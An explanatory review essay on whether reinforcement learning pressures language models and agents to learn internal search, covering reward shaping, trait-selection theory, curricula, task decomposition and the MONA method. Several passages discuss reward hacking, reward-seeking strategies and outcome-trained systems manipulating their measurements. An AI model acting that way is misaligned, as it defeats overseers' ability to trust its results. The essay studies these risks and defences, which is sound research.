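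Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, and another receives only the ordinary reward but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates for every action in state $s$. Both learners' gaps contain the extra terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which come from the reward in the first learner and from the estimates in the second. So if both have the same experiences, they make the same updates, and their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the two learners rank the actions identically. If they choose actions by comparing those estimates, their behavior is indistinguishable.

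In this sense, shaping gives the learner a head start without changing its goal. The designer's guess serves as the learner's initial estimate, which experience then corrects.

Many methods for training language models keep no such estimates. They make each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. Potential-based shaping lowers that reward by $\Phi(s_t)$ whichever action the agent takes at step $t$ (assuming no discounting and a potential of zero at the end), so on average it favours no action over any other. It can make the updates less noisy, but it can't change their average direction. If the method only compares the total scores of several attempts at the same task, shaping has no effect, because it shifts every total by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. So an intermediate reward that changes the average direction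 of the updates in such a method does more than give the learner a head start.

### The reward left over for look-ahead

Suppose that guidance marks the right step 95 per cent of the time, that the errors are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the attempt. An agent that always follows the guidance completes a 5-step task 77 per cent of the time. If look-ahead catches half of the errors, the rate rises to 88 per cent. On a 50-step task, the same look-ahead raises the rate from 8 to 28 per cent. So the gain from look-ahead may be too small to matter on short tasks but large on long ones, even though the guidance is equally accurate on both. Real agents can often recover from a wrong step, which would reduce the effect.

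An agent could also memorize where the guidance fails, but only if the same failures recur, so defenders of the postponement view emphasize variety. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks to forage in arenas newly generated by a program, so memorizing a route would not work. The networks had to explore, remember where they had found food, and survive. They developed structured exploration and what the researchers call implicit future planning, although they had no built-in planner.

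This is some evidence for the postponement view, but it doesn't settle it. A network's activations can contain information about where it will go next either because it compared several routes or because it has begun a habit that runs for many steps. Only comparing routes is search. The researchers needed neuroscience tools to find the planning, so ordinary scores would not have revealed it.

Selection also continues after training. Developers train many versions of a system, test them, and build on the ones that do best. They may keep a system because it completes long tasks, whatever reward trained it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models this with tools from population genetics, treating training recipes as a population from which each generation draws its parents. The trait it studies is how strongly a recipe's later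 training brings in new kinds of task, but the arithmetic works for any trait that one generation passes to the next. If $\alpha$ is the trait, $f$ the recipe's fitness (here, its test score), and developers keep recipes in proportion to fitness, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\alpha)}{\bar{f}}.$$

Suppose that 20 per cent of training recipes produce systems that search, and that these systems succeed on 60 per cent of long test tasks while the rest succeed on 40 per cent. If developers keep recipes in proportion to their success, the share that produce searchers rises to about 27 per cent after one round. It would rise much faster if developers kept only the best recipe.

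The paper also describes how this can fail, for instance when training teaches a model to exploit flaws in its reward, or to do better on a proxy while getting worse at the real job. A more basic limit is that choosing among finished systems provides very little selection. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, and choosing one system out of 1,000 provides at most 10. Developers can find a searcher this way if training has already produced one, but 10 bits aren't nearly enough to build one. Small advantages could add up over several generations if each new system inherits something from the last.

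### What theories of trait selection imply about search

Researchers have recently begun to put the idea of selection pressure into equations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any property that can be scored for a model's response to a prompt. Let $z$ be the score and $\omega$ the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of a response. The average level of the trait then changes by

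$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\omega\,\Delta z\right].$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance is positive when an update raises the probability of responses with the trait relative to the others. The remaining term covers responses whose own trait score changes. The reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it appears in responses that get high reward for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

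For written search, whether a text compares several plans depends only on the text, so the text's score stays the same when the network changes, and the last term is zero. If 20 per cent of a model's responses contain search and an update makes those responses 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 30 per cent.

Internal search is harder to track, because one network can find a move by searching and its successor can produce the same move from habit. The last term then matters and can be negative. A network might find good moves by searching during training and then learn to produce them from habit, so that search fades without any visible change in behaviour. In their experiment on internal traits, Soubki and colleagues kept the last term at zero by training only the layers above the one where they measured the trait.

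Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that helps with only one task can gain from at most 10 updates, while a strategy that helps with every task can gain from all 1,000.

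The blog post *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. In that model, a general strategy that was rarer at the start could still win if training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

If search helps across tasks in the same way, the same reasoning favours it, which supports the postponement view. But whether search does help in this way is disputed. A theory of trait selection can predict how fast search will spread only if we already know how strongly search is associated with reinforcement. Other skills also help across tasks and compete with search. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that probably generalises well without being reward-seeking, and arithmetic isn't search either. Seeking reward doesn't require search, because a model could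 have a general habit of doing whatever looks likely to score well.

### How a delay can become permanent

The theorem guarantees that a system can still earn reward by looking ahead, but not that it will ever learn to do so in training. Developers stop training long before the optimum, at a point that depends on budgets and test scores.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex ones with low regret. Agents trained in a small grid world did develop this way, with regret falling in sudden steps and a measure of the network's complexity rising at the same moments. If search is one of the complex solutions, it would arrive late, and a run that ended a step too soon would leave a system that relies on habits. On the compression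 argument, though, a search routine is simpler than the habits it replaces, so it might arrive early. The stepwise pattern alone is not enough to determine whether search arrives early or late.

What a system learned early can also slow down what it learns later. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this in GRPO, one of the group-based training methods. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts and those attempts have a mean advantage of $\bar{A}$ (how far they score above the group's average, in standardised units), then each batch raises the behaviour's weight by

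$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. With the same mean advantage, a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts gains weight 50 times faster than one that appears in 1 per cent. The report found that the behaviours present after imitation training did predict those present after reinforcement learning, but that their frequency could change dramatically in between. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward.

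This is a problem for the postponement view. While guidance is good, habits do well and become common, and attempts at search become rare. When the tasks get harder, search may have a large advantage but a tiny $\pi$. If $\pi$ is zero, search can't grow at all. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A trait became more common if it went together with reward, but not if no action displayed it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the general pattern as the rich getting richer, where the first strategies a model explores shape what it finally learns.

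Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment in which models learned a poor shortcut. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions, each with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying suggestions that are right half the time scores 50 per cent, and working out every answer would have scored 100, but the models didn't learn to do that in 100 updates of training. The model was very small, though, and had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to write out its working. Longer training might have got it past the shortcut, and the experiment tested arithmetic, not planning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training will find whatever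 reward is left.

*Select and Improve* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It separates two effects of reinforcement learning, which are choosing among reasoning strategies a model already has and improving a strategy. Models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards gained nothing from reinforcement learning on easy problems. Models that had learned both did gain, because training could match the strategy to the problem, but their strategies improved only with training on harder problems of six to nine steps. This fits the postponement view, which predicts that harder tasks bring out abilities that easy tasks don't. But the benefit of starting with several strategies suggests that if a system has learned only one kind of habit, later selection has fewer options to choose from.

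*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that training changes models along a nearly straight path. Across eight language models and seven algorithms, a single direction of change accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, and early checkpoints were enough to predict how far the model would move along it. This fits poorly with the sudden steps in the grid world and makes a late switch from habit to search look less likely. But a straight path on one set of tasks doesn't rule out a turn when the tasks change. Researchers have also run a more direct test, taking guidance away during training to see what the system does.

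### Two networks, one behaviour

The argument would still have a gap even if training reached the optimum, because habit and search can implement the same optimal policy and would then earn the same reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a case much like that of the red doors. In a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, an agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Inferring a reward from behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. An optimal agent trained on a shaped reward can behave identically for ever to one trained on the original.

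When habit and search earn equal reward, something else determines which one the system learns. It might be which is simpler, which takes less compute to run, or which one training reaches first. Varying the mazes makes ties rarer, but a rule of thumb that works in every maze would still tie with search.

### The doubt about the premise

Shaping can only postpone the pressure to learn search if that pressure exists, and the August 2022 blog post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that it mostly doesn't. The post objects that the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues ignores limits on computation. A human programmer looks for the shortest program that solves a problem, which is usually some kind of search if computing is unlimited. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, instead adjusts a calculation of fixed size. The post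 imagines one with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Every plan the network examines uses some of this limited capacity, which it could have used for better habits.

The post allows that search might still work better than habits in places with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. It also allows that networks might still learn to steer towards a target without search, as a thermostat does. It addresses the usual comparison to human evolution by noting that genes must fit the instructions for a brain into a small space, which favours short descriptions, whereas today's networks have spare parameters.

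Commenters raised several objections to the argument. One asked why a network had to use either pure search or none, and expected networks to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. The post's author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but thought that if a network takes only a few steps of search from a very good starting point, most of the result comes from the starting point.

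John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the definition. He defines search as any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and checking their consequences is only the crudest version, he argued, and people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The author replied that someone who directly evaluates only a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much searching. Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. A network that solved problems in Wentworth's way without comparing courses of action would not count as searching in the sense used here, though it might be just as capable and worrying.

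In another reply, a commenter defended the preference for simplicity by arguing that simple behaviours correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so a process that starts from a random setting is more likely to reach one. The author answered that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which isn't the same as having a short description. As a counterexample, the author described a model that is one square grid of random numbers, whose behaviour generally has no description shorter than the grid. The commenter's argument relied on grouping roughly similar behaviours together, and neither person proved a result for realistic networks.

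In the same thread, the author thought that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, was very probably not comparing many possibilities before it acted, even though it played superbly. Another commenter replied that a bundle of habits couldn't have built a steam engine without long trial and error. Both may be right, since habits help far more in a game that a system has practised at enormous length than in inventing a new machine.

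The argument that search takes too much computation is strongest for tasks where good habits exist and the network must answer at once. This is consistent with the finding of Laidlaw and colleagues that many standard benchmarks need hardly any look-ahead. The argument is weaker for long, varied tasks, and weaker still for language models that write before they act. Each new word gives such a model another pass through its network, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of steps and can write out several plans and compare them. Pressure to look ahead could therefore increase the amount of search in a model's text while leaving each pass as reactive as before.

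## The view that sparse rewards need a curriculum before they can teach planning

Some researchers think that sparse rewards can't teach planning until an agent has learned enough from easier tasks to succeed sometimes, because a reward it never earns favours no behaviour over any other. On this view, a curriculum doesn't remove or delay the pressure to plan, because that pressure doesn't exist until the curriculum has made the reward attainable.

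### Twenty steps, four choices

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step offers 4 actions, and only one sequence of actions earns the reward. An agent acting at random finds that sequence about once in $4^{20}$ (roughly 1.1 trillion) attempts. If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it needs about 4 attempts to find the last action. Once it has learned that action, it starts two steps from the end and again needs about 4 attempts, since only one action is still unknown. Working back to the beginning this way takes about 80 attempts.

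The figure of 80 assumes that the agent learns each action from one success and never forgets it, and that somebody can place the agent near the end, which requires already having one solution. A perfect potential requires much more knowledge, because the designer must also know the values of states that are not on the solution path.

In group-based training, a group in which every attempt fails produces no update, so most of the trillion random attempts would be wasted. Even for an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 99.2 per cent of groups of 8 would produce no update.

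### A proof that easy cases matter

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this view in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their task has two separate chains of $n$ points each. The prompt lists the arrows between the points in arbitrary order and names a starting point, and the model has to name the last point in that starting point's chain. The model may write other points first, but its answer is the first of the two end points it writes. Only a correct answer earns the reward, so guessing an end point succeeds half the time.

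A transformer applies a fixed number of layers each time it produces an output, and theorists believe, but haven't proved, that this prevents it from computing some long series of dependent operations. The paper shows that the chain task can encode one such series, working out the combined effect of many successive shuffles of five objects. If they are right, then for any fixed number of layers, there is some chain length and mix of starting points on which a model that answers immediately falls a fixed amount short of a perfect score. Allowing a fixed number of intermediate steps doesn't help, but a single layer is enough if the model can write any number of points.

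When the model writes, it can follow the arrows to the end. It can also step mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, and it will eventually reach the right end as long as it almost never changes chains. Both methods can earn nearly full marks because the reward doesn't penalise length.

Which method training finds, if any, depends on what the paper calls simplicity mass. A training set has $s$-simplicity mass $c$ if a fraction $c$ of its examples start within $s$ steps of the end. Suppose that $c$ is above zero for some fixed $s$, and that any remaining examples start far from the end. Then, after a training time that grows no faster than

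$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

each step the model writes follows the arrow with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds from every starting point, including points further from the end than any in training.

Suppose instead that every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Then the probability of any set of written sequences stays within $\varepsilon$ of its initial value until the training time reaches at least $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$. The model therefore learns essentially nothing in any feasible amount of time.

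The reason is a little surprising, because this model gets plenty of reward. Let $h(v)$ be the chance that a model starting at $v$ makes at least one long jump, meaning a step that changes its distance from the end of a chain by two or more. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so its chance of success is

$$S(v) = \big(1 - h(v)\big)\,\bar S(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(v),$$

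where $\bar S(v)$ is the chance of success without a jump. If the model jumps on 20 per cent of its steps, it gets through 3 steps without jumping about half the time, but through 50 steps only about once in 70,000 attempts. From far away, then, success is a coin toss whatever the model's habits are. The reward arrives half the time and still gives no information about which steps were good. Close to the end, following the arrows clearly pays, and because the model uses the same few weights at every point, the rule it learns there works everywhere.

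The proof assumes a single simplified layer, exact gradients and a model that already slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones. Training therefore amplifies a tendency the model already has. The same pattern appeared in simulations that dropped most of the technical assumptions.

They also trained language models on systems of arithmetic equations, in which one variable may depend on several others. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, solved 52.9 per cent of new complexity-15 problems after training only on problems of that complexity. It solved 96.2 per cent after training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15, and 91.6 per cent when the mixture stopped at 10. A second model, which had first learned from worked solutions to simpler problems, solved 43.2 per cent of complexity-20 problems after training only on hard problems and 84.8 per cent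 after mixed training. Including easy problems still helped substantially when the researchers held the number of difficulty levels constant, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

The hard-only models get half the problems right, so Ran-Milo and colleagues overstate the result when they say these models fail entirely to generalise. They also report that training only on very simple problems failed, although the theorem allows a training set of only easy cases. For real language models, easy examples seem to be necessary but not sufficient.

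The small transformer learned to write down its steps along a path on which every point has one outgoing arrow, so it never compares alternatives as full search would. The language models did something slightly more elaborate. On a version of the equations with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forwards. This order is efficient, but it is still multi-step reasoning along one route.

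### A task with several branches

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a task that leaves more room for search. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches running out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. Nothing at the centre marks the right branch, so a model that works outwards has to follow a branch and back up if it ends in the wrong place.

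Ordinary group-based training left a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a success rate of zero on a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points, as expected. A method that encourages varied attempts and two that reward individual steps did no better. The step-reward methods calculated each reward by completing the attempt several times from before the step and several times from after it, then comparing the success rates. When every completion fails, both rates are zero and so is the reward. Dense rewards that depend on the learner's own successes therefore provide no signal when it never succeeds.

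The researchers then had more capable models produce the completions. This gave a non-zero signal on half or more of the steps, but the learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. A reward computed from a known solution can avoid this problem and get training started without a curriculum, because it doesn't depend on any model's completions. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* gives credit for each intermediate result that also appears in a reference solution, which improved a model on very hard mathematics problems where a final reward alone achieved nothing.

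On the star task, adding an equal number of easier stars, with five branches of five points each, was enough for the model to learn the hard ones with no change to the training algorithm. Other easy stars didn't help. When the easy stars had two branches, the model often explored two branches of a ten-branch star before answering. When they had five branches of only two points each, it learned to look the answer up directly and showed no sign of backing up on the hard stars. In both cases it learned only the easy half of its training set. Mixing all the sizes together worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easy tasks are useful.

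This is better evidence about search than the chain task, because the failed curricula produced recognisable habits suited to their easy cases. A curriculum selects for whatever solves its easy tasks, so it helps with planning only if those tasks already require some. A high score still doesn't prove that the model compares branches, because it could start from the tip and trace the only path back to the centre, which takes no search.

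### Longer chains, in stages

*h1* chains problems so that each answer feeds into the next question. In one example, the model calculates a babysitter's pay, which sets the price of a wallet, and the amount still to be saved becomes the length of a letter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each stage. The table compares the percentage of new problems it solved with the results of three alternatives that used the same amount of compute.

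| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The untrained model answered 82.8 per cent of single questions correctly, which would give 68.5 per cent on pairs if errors were independent. It scored 35.1 per cent on pairs, so solving long chains requires some ability beyond accuracy on each question, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The curriculum improved this ability, but training on single questions barely did. On a 2024 competition paper, the curriculum raised accuracy from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, a factor of 2.06, while ordinary training on single questions reached 6.9 per cent.

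The paper also estimates how many attempts a useful update needs. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update grows with $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $s_h$ is the chance of getting all $h$ steps right. If each step is right 50 per cent of the time, a 20-step chain succeeds about once in a million attempts, so $N$ has to grow exponentially with length. If training instead moves to the next length only when the newest step is nearly always right, the number of attempts per update grows only in proportion to the length. For example, a 20-step chain succeeds 50 per cent of the time when each step is about 96.6 per cent reliable. Rewarding every step separately achieves the same scaling.

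The calculation treats each length as a separate skill and assumes that the model forgets nothing. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that one rule works for every length. The measurements fall in between. Training on chains of up to length three raised accuracy on chains of length four from 6.7 to 15.6 per cent, and training on chains of length four then raised it to 18.2 per cent.

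These gains provide little evidence about search, because each prompt lists the questions in the order the model should answer them. The model has to carry results forward over a long calculation, as a planner must, but it doesn't have to choose a plan.

In the table, training on the random mixture left the model far worse than no training, which is surprising because mixtures worked well for Ran-Milo and colleagues and on the star task. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), also predicts that mixtures should work. In their model, problems beyond a critical length give an almost flat gradient at the start, but easier problems in the mixture become learnable first and then make slightly harder ones learnable, without a schedule. Progress is smooth if neighbouring difficulty levels are close together, but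 large gaps cause long stalls followed by jumps. Lengths 1 to 5 have no large gaps, so the collapse in *h1* may be due more to unstable training than to the lack of an order.

Other comparisons don't settle whether order matters. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order on synthetic reasoning tasks, while *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that order alone could substantially change results in mathematics. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard curriculum did best on Sudoku, a mixed schedule on synthetic mathematics problems and a random one on code. The evidence that training needs some solvable tasks is much stronger than the evidence that those tasks must come first.

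Practical limits sometimes determine the order of training. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours, too long to run in full for every update, so it raises the time limit in stages. A judge model scores the unfinished work against a rubric, so the agent gets partial credit as well as a curriculum.

### A curriculum that taught a route

An older experiment shows that a curriculum can make a sparse reward reachable and still teach something close to a memorised routine. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent on an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and jewels. Random play earned the first reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one successful game and started the agent near the end of it. Whenever the agent matched the recorded score from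 there in at least 20 per cent of attempts, they moved the start further back.

The agent eventually played from the beginning and scored 74,500, against 71,500 for the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier method. Much of its play matched the recording. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. Random actions on 1 per cent of steps cut the average to 8,400. Human players also do worse under such disturbances, but their scores fall less.

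The agent had learned more than a list of button presses, though. Waiting for up to 30 steps at the start did little harm, and it collected diamonds that the recording had missed. It couldn't reproduce the recorded states exactly, so it had to cope with similar ones. Still, the game never varies, so the curriculum solved the problem of finding a reward without requiring the agent to compare routes.

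Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, measured a similar narrowing in language agents and then partly reversed it. They first trained an agent in a simulated online shop by moving its starting point backwards through successful attempts. Each group of eight short attempts came to reach fewer different points, with the average falling from 4.08 to 2.21. They then trained from the real start and let the agent wander off the recorded path, and the average rose to 6.68 before settling at 4.92. Part of the rise may only reflect the wider choice at the beginning of a shopping task. Without the paper's method of assigning credit, adding the second stage raised the success rate from 68.8 to 74.7 per cent. Practice away from the known route therefore helped, although the result doesn't show whether the agent was planning or had just learned more routes.

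### Whether the sparse reward is really at fault

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a reason to doubt that sparse rewards are the obstacle. Suppose a learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total score. It can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then use them as though someone had scored every step. The resulting error in judging a policy is at most a constant times

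$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal D|$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. Nothing here grows exponentially with $H$ unless $C$ does. The paper concludes that scoring only outcomes is no harder statistically than scoring steps, apart from factors that grow modestly with the horizon.

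The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy of interest takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded attempts do. In the 20-step task, the correct policy always takes the right last action from the right place, while random attempts do so once in $4^{20}$, so $C$ is about 1.1 trillion. If the attempts instead start equally often from each of the 20 points on the correct path, each right action appears in at least one attempt in 80, and $C$ is at most 80. (The theorem assumes a fixed starting point, so this example only illustrates coverage.) The theorem is therefore compatible with the case for curricula, because a curriculum is one way to provide the coverage that the theorem assumes.

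Coverage is especially demanding for language models. If the situation includes all the text so far, covering every situation means covering every complete attempt, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss training on preferences one token at a time.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), has the learner explore instead of using recorded data. Its algorithm tries whatever might still turn out well, and the number of attempts it needs grows with $H^3$ and with a measure of how well the best possible data set could cover every policy. In the 20-step task, if all wrong actions lead to the same dead end, that measure is at most 8, because each step has only two situations and four actions. So the task takes a trillion attempts only if the learner explores at random, and one that explored systematically could manage without a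 curriculum.

This limits the view, but so far mostly in theory. The general algorithm requires an optimisation that the paper describes as computationally inefficient. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome rewards need exponentially more attempts than step rewards, even though the learner already knows how its actions change the situation. When each choice of words creates a new situation, the measure can grow as fast as the number of possible texts. A language agent that learns by sampling attempts still needs a source of first successes, such as easier tasks or training on worked examples.

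## Keeping the planning with people: task decomposition and short-horizon training

A curriculum prepares an agent to do a whole long task. Some researchers would rather not train AI systems on such tasks. People would do the long-term planning, or build it into how the work is organised, and the systems would train on short pieces. This avoids sparse rewards, because each piece is short enough to score. Supporters also see it as a safety measure, since a system that is never rewarded for a long plan seems less likely to learn to make one.

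### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contains the broadest version of the idea. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each developed by people to perform a particular task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He objected to picturing it as a single mind with its own goals. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could grow to cover everything a general agent could do without any part of it pursuing a broad goal.

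Drexler uses engineering design to show how this would divide a planning task. One component talks to the client, and another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results. People review the proposals and decide what to build. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions too, because a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer people excellent options. The exceptions are contests of speed, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading.

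This arrangement still involves a lot of search, but in a component that engineers can identify. Drexler wants to limit how far the search reaches. If a task has limits in space, time and scope, effects beyond those limits add nothing to the score, so training doesn't favour systems that pursue them. If the score also penalises computation, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't use.

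Drexler predicts that, under suitable pressures, a network trained with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a route planner, won't develop the same capability internally. If so, decomposing tasks would remove the pressure to learn planning. The prediction rests on argument rather than experiment, and it is most convincing for a network that starts with no ability to plan. A language model has already learned a great deal from human writing, including written plans, before anyone gives it a narrow job. Training would have to remove its planning ability, which would happen only if keeping that ability were significantly penalized.

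### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes decomposition about as far as it can go. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that attempt the whole puzzle at once succeed reliably only up to five or six disks, or 31 or 63 moves.

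In their system, MAKER, each call to a language model chooses a single move and sees only the information it needs for that move. Further calls vote on the same move, and an answer wins once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability $p$ and every error is the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

Suppose each call is right 99 per cent of the time. Without voting, the system would probably go wrong within the first hundred moves. Requiring a lead of 3 votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and a lead of 4 gives about 99 per cent. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers, because they are more likely to contain other errors. Relatively small models were enough for it to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

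People supplied the structure of the solution. Meyerson and colleagues were studying execution, so they took the definition of a step as given, and they describe how to discover good decompositions automatically as an open question. The puzzle also needs no look-ahead with the standard method. With 20 disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, and repeats. A model given that rule, the current position and the previous move could act as a reactive policy for a million steps.

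A long horizon therefore creates no pressure to plan if people can cut the task into steps that a model usually gets right on its own. Voting makes occasional slips rarer, but it doesn't help when a step needs foresight that the model lacks. If a step is misleading and only 40 per cent of calls get it right, requiring a lead of 4 votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to about 16 per cent. The agent in the earlier grid example faced this kind of step, since its first correct step led away from the goal.

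### Judging the steps instead of the result

Most long tasks have no simple rule for each step, so someone has to judge whether a step is good. A trainer can supervise outcomes, rewarding whatever produced a good result, or supervise process, rewarding a step because it is a sensible way to do the job. For example, if someone asks an assistant whether iron supplements would help them, a trainer can judge whether the assistant found the relevant trials and weighed them properly, without waiting to see how the person's health changes.

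Supporters of process supervision point out that good outcome data often doesn't exist. For example, nobody can try a fifty-year policy a thousand times to find out which adviser was best. They also worry that a system trained on outcomes will learn to influence the measurements instead of achieving the result. They propose splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and training on human examples and feedback for those. A model can also do the splitting, since that is itself a short task that a person can check, but then the model makes the plan and people only review it.

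Sceptics expect competition to undo this arrangement. A developer who can measure the final result can usually improve it by training all the components together, but the components then no longer have separate roles that people understand. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to networks trained as a whole. Some economic pressure favours separate components, because a company that builds robot arms may find it cheaper to reuse a general vision network than to train one system to turn camera images directly into movements.

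Scoring the steps doesn't shorten the training horizon by itself, either. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the scores, so an early step still gets credit for any later score it helped bring about.

### How MONA cuts the link

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, through two or more steps that work only in combination.

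Training with MONA goes as follows. The agent takes an action and may receive an immediate reward, $r^I$. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate as a second reward, $r^A$, without looking at what the action actually led to. The training algorithm then treats the step as a complete episode, so the agent learns to choose

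$$\arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead choose

$$\arg\max_a \left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right),$$

where $V(s')$ is the total reward that the agent goes on to collect from the next state. MONA replaces the actual future with the overseer's opinion of it.

The approval is a kind of reward shaping, but MONA uses it for a different purpose. In ordinary training, potential-based shaping would leave an optimal reward hack optimal. MONA can remove the incentive for the hack because it leaves out the later rewards. Cheng and colleagues lengthened the horizon during training to weaken their heuristic's influence, but MONA can keep the horizon short throughout because the overseer's influence is intended.

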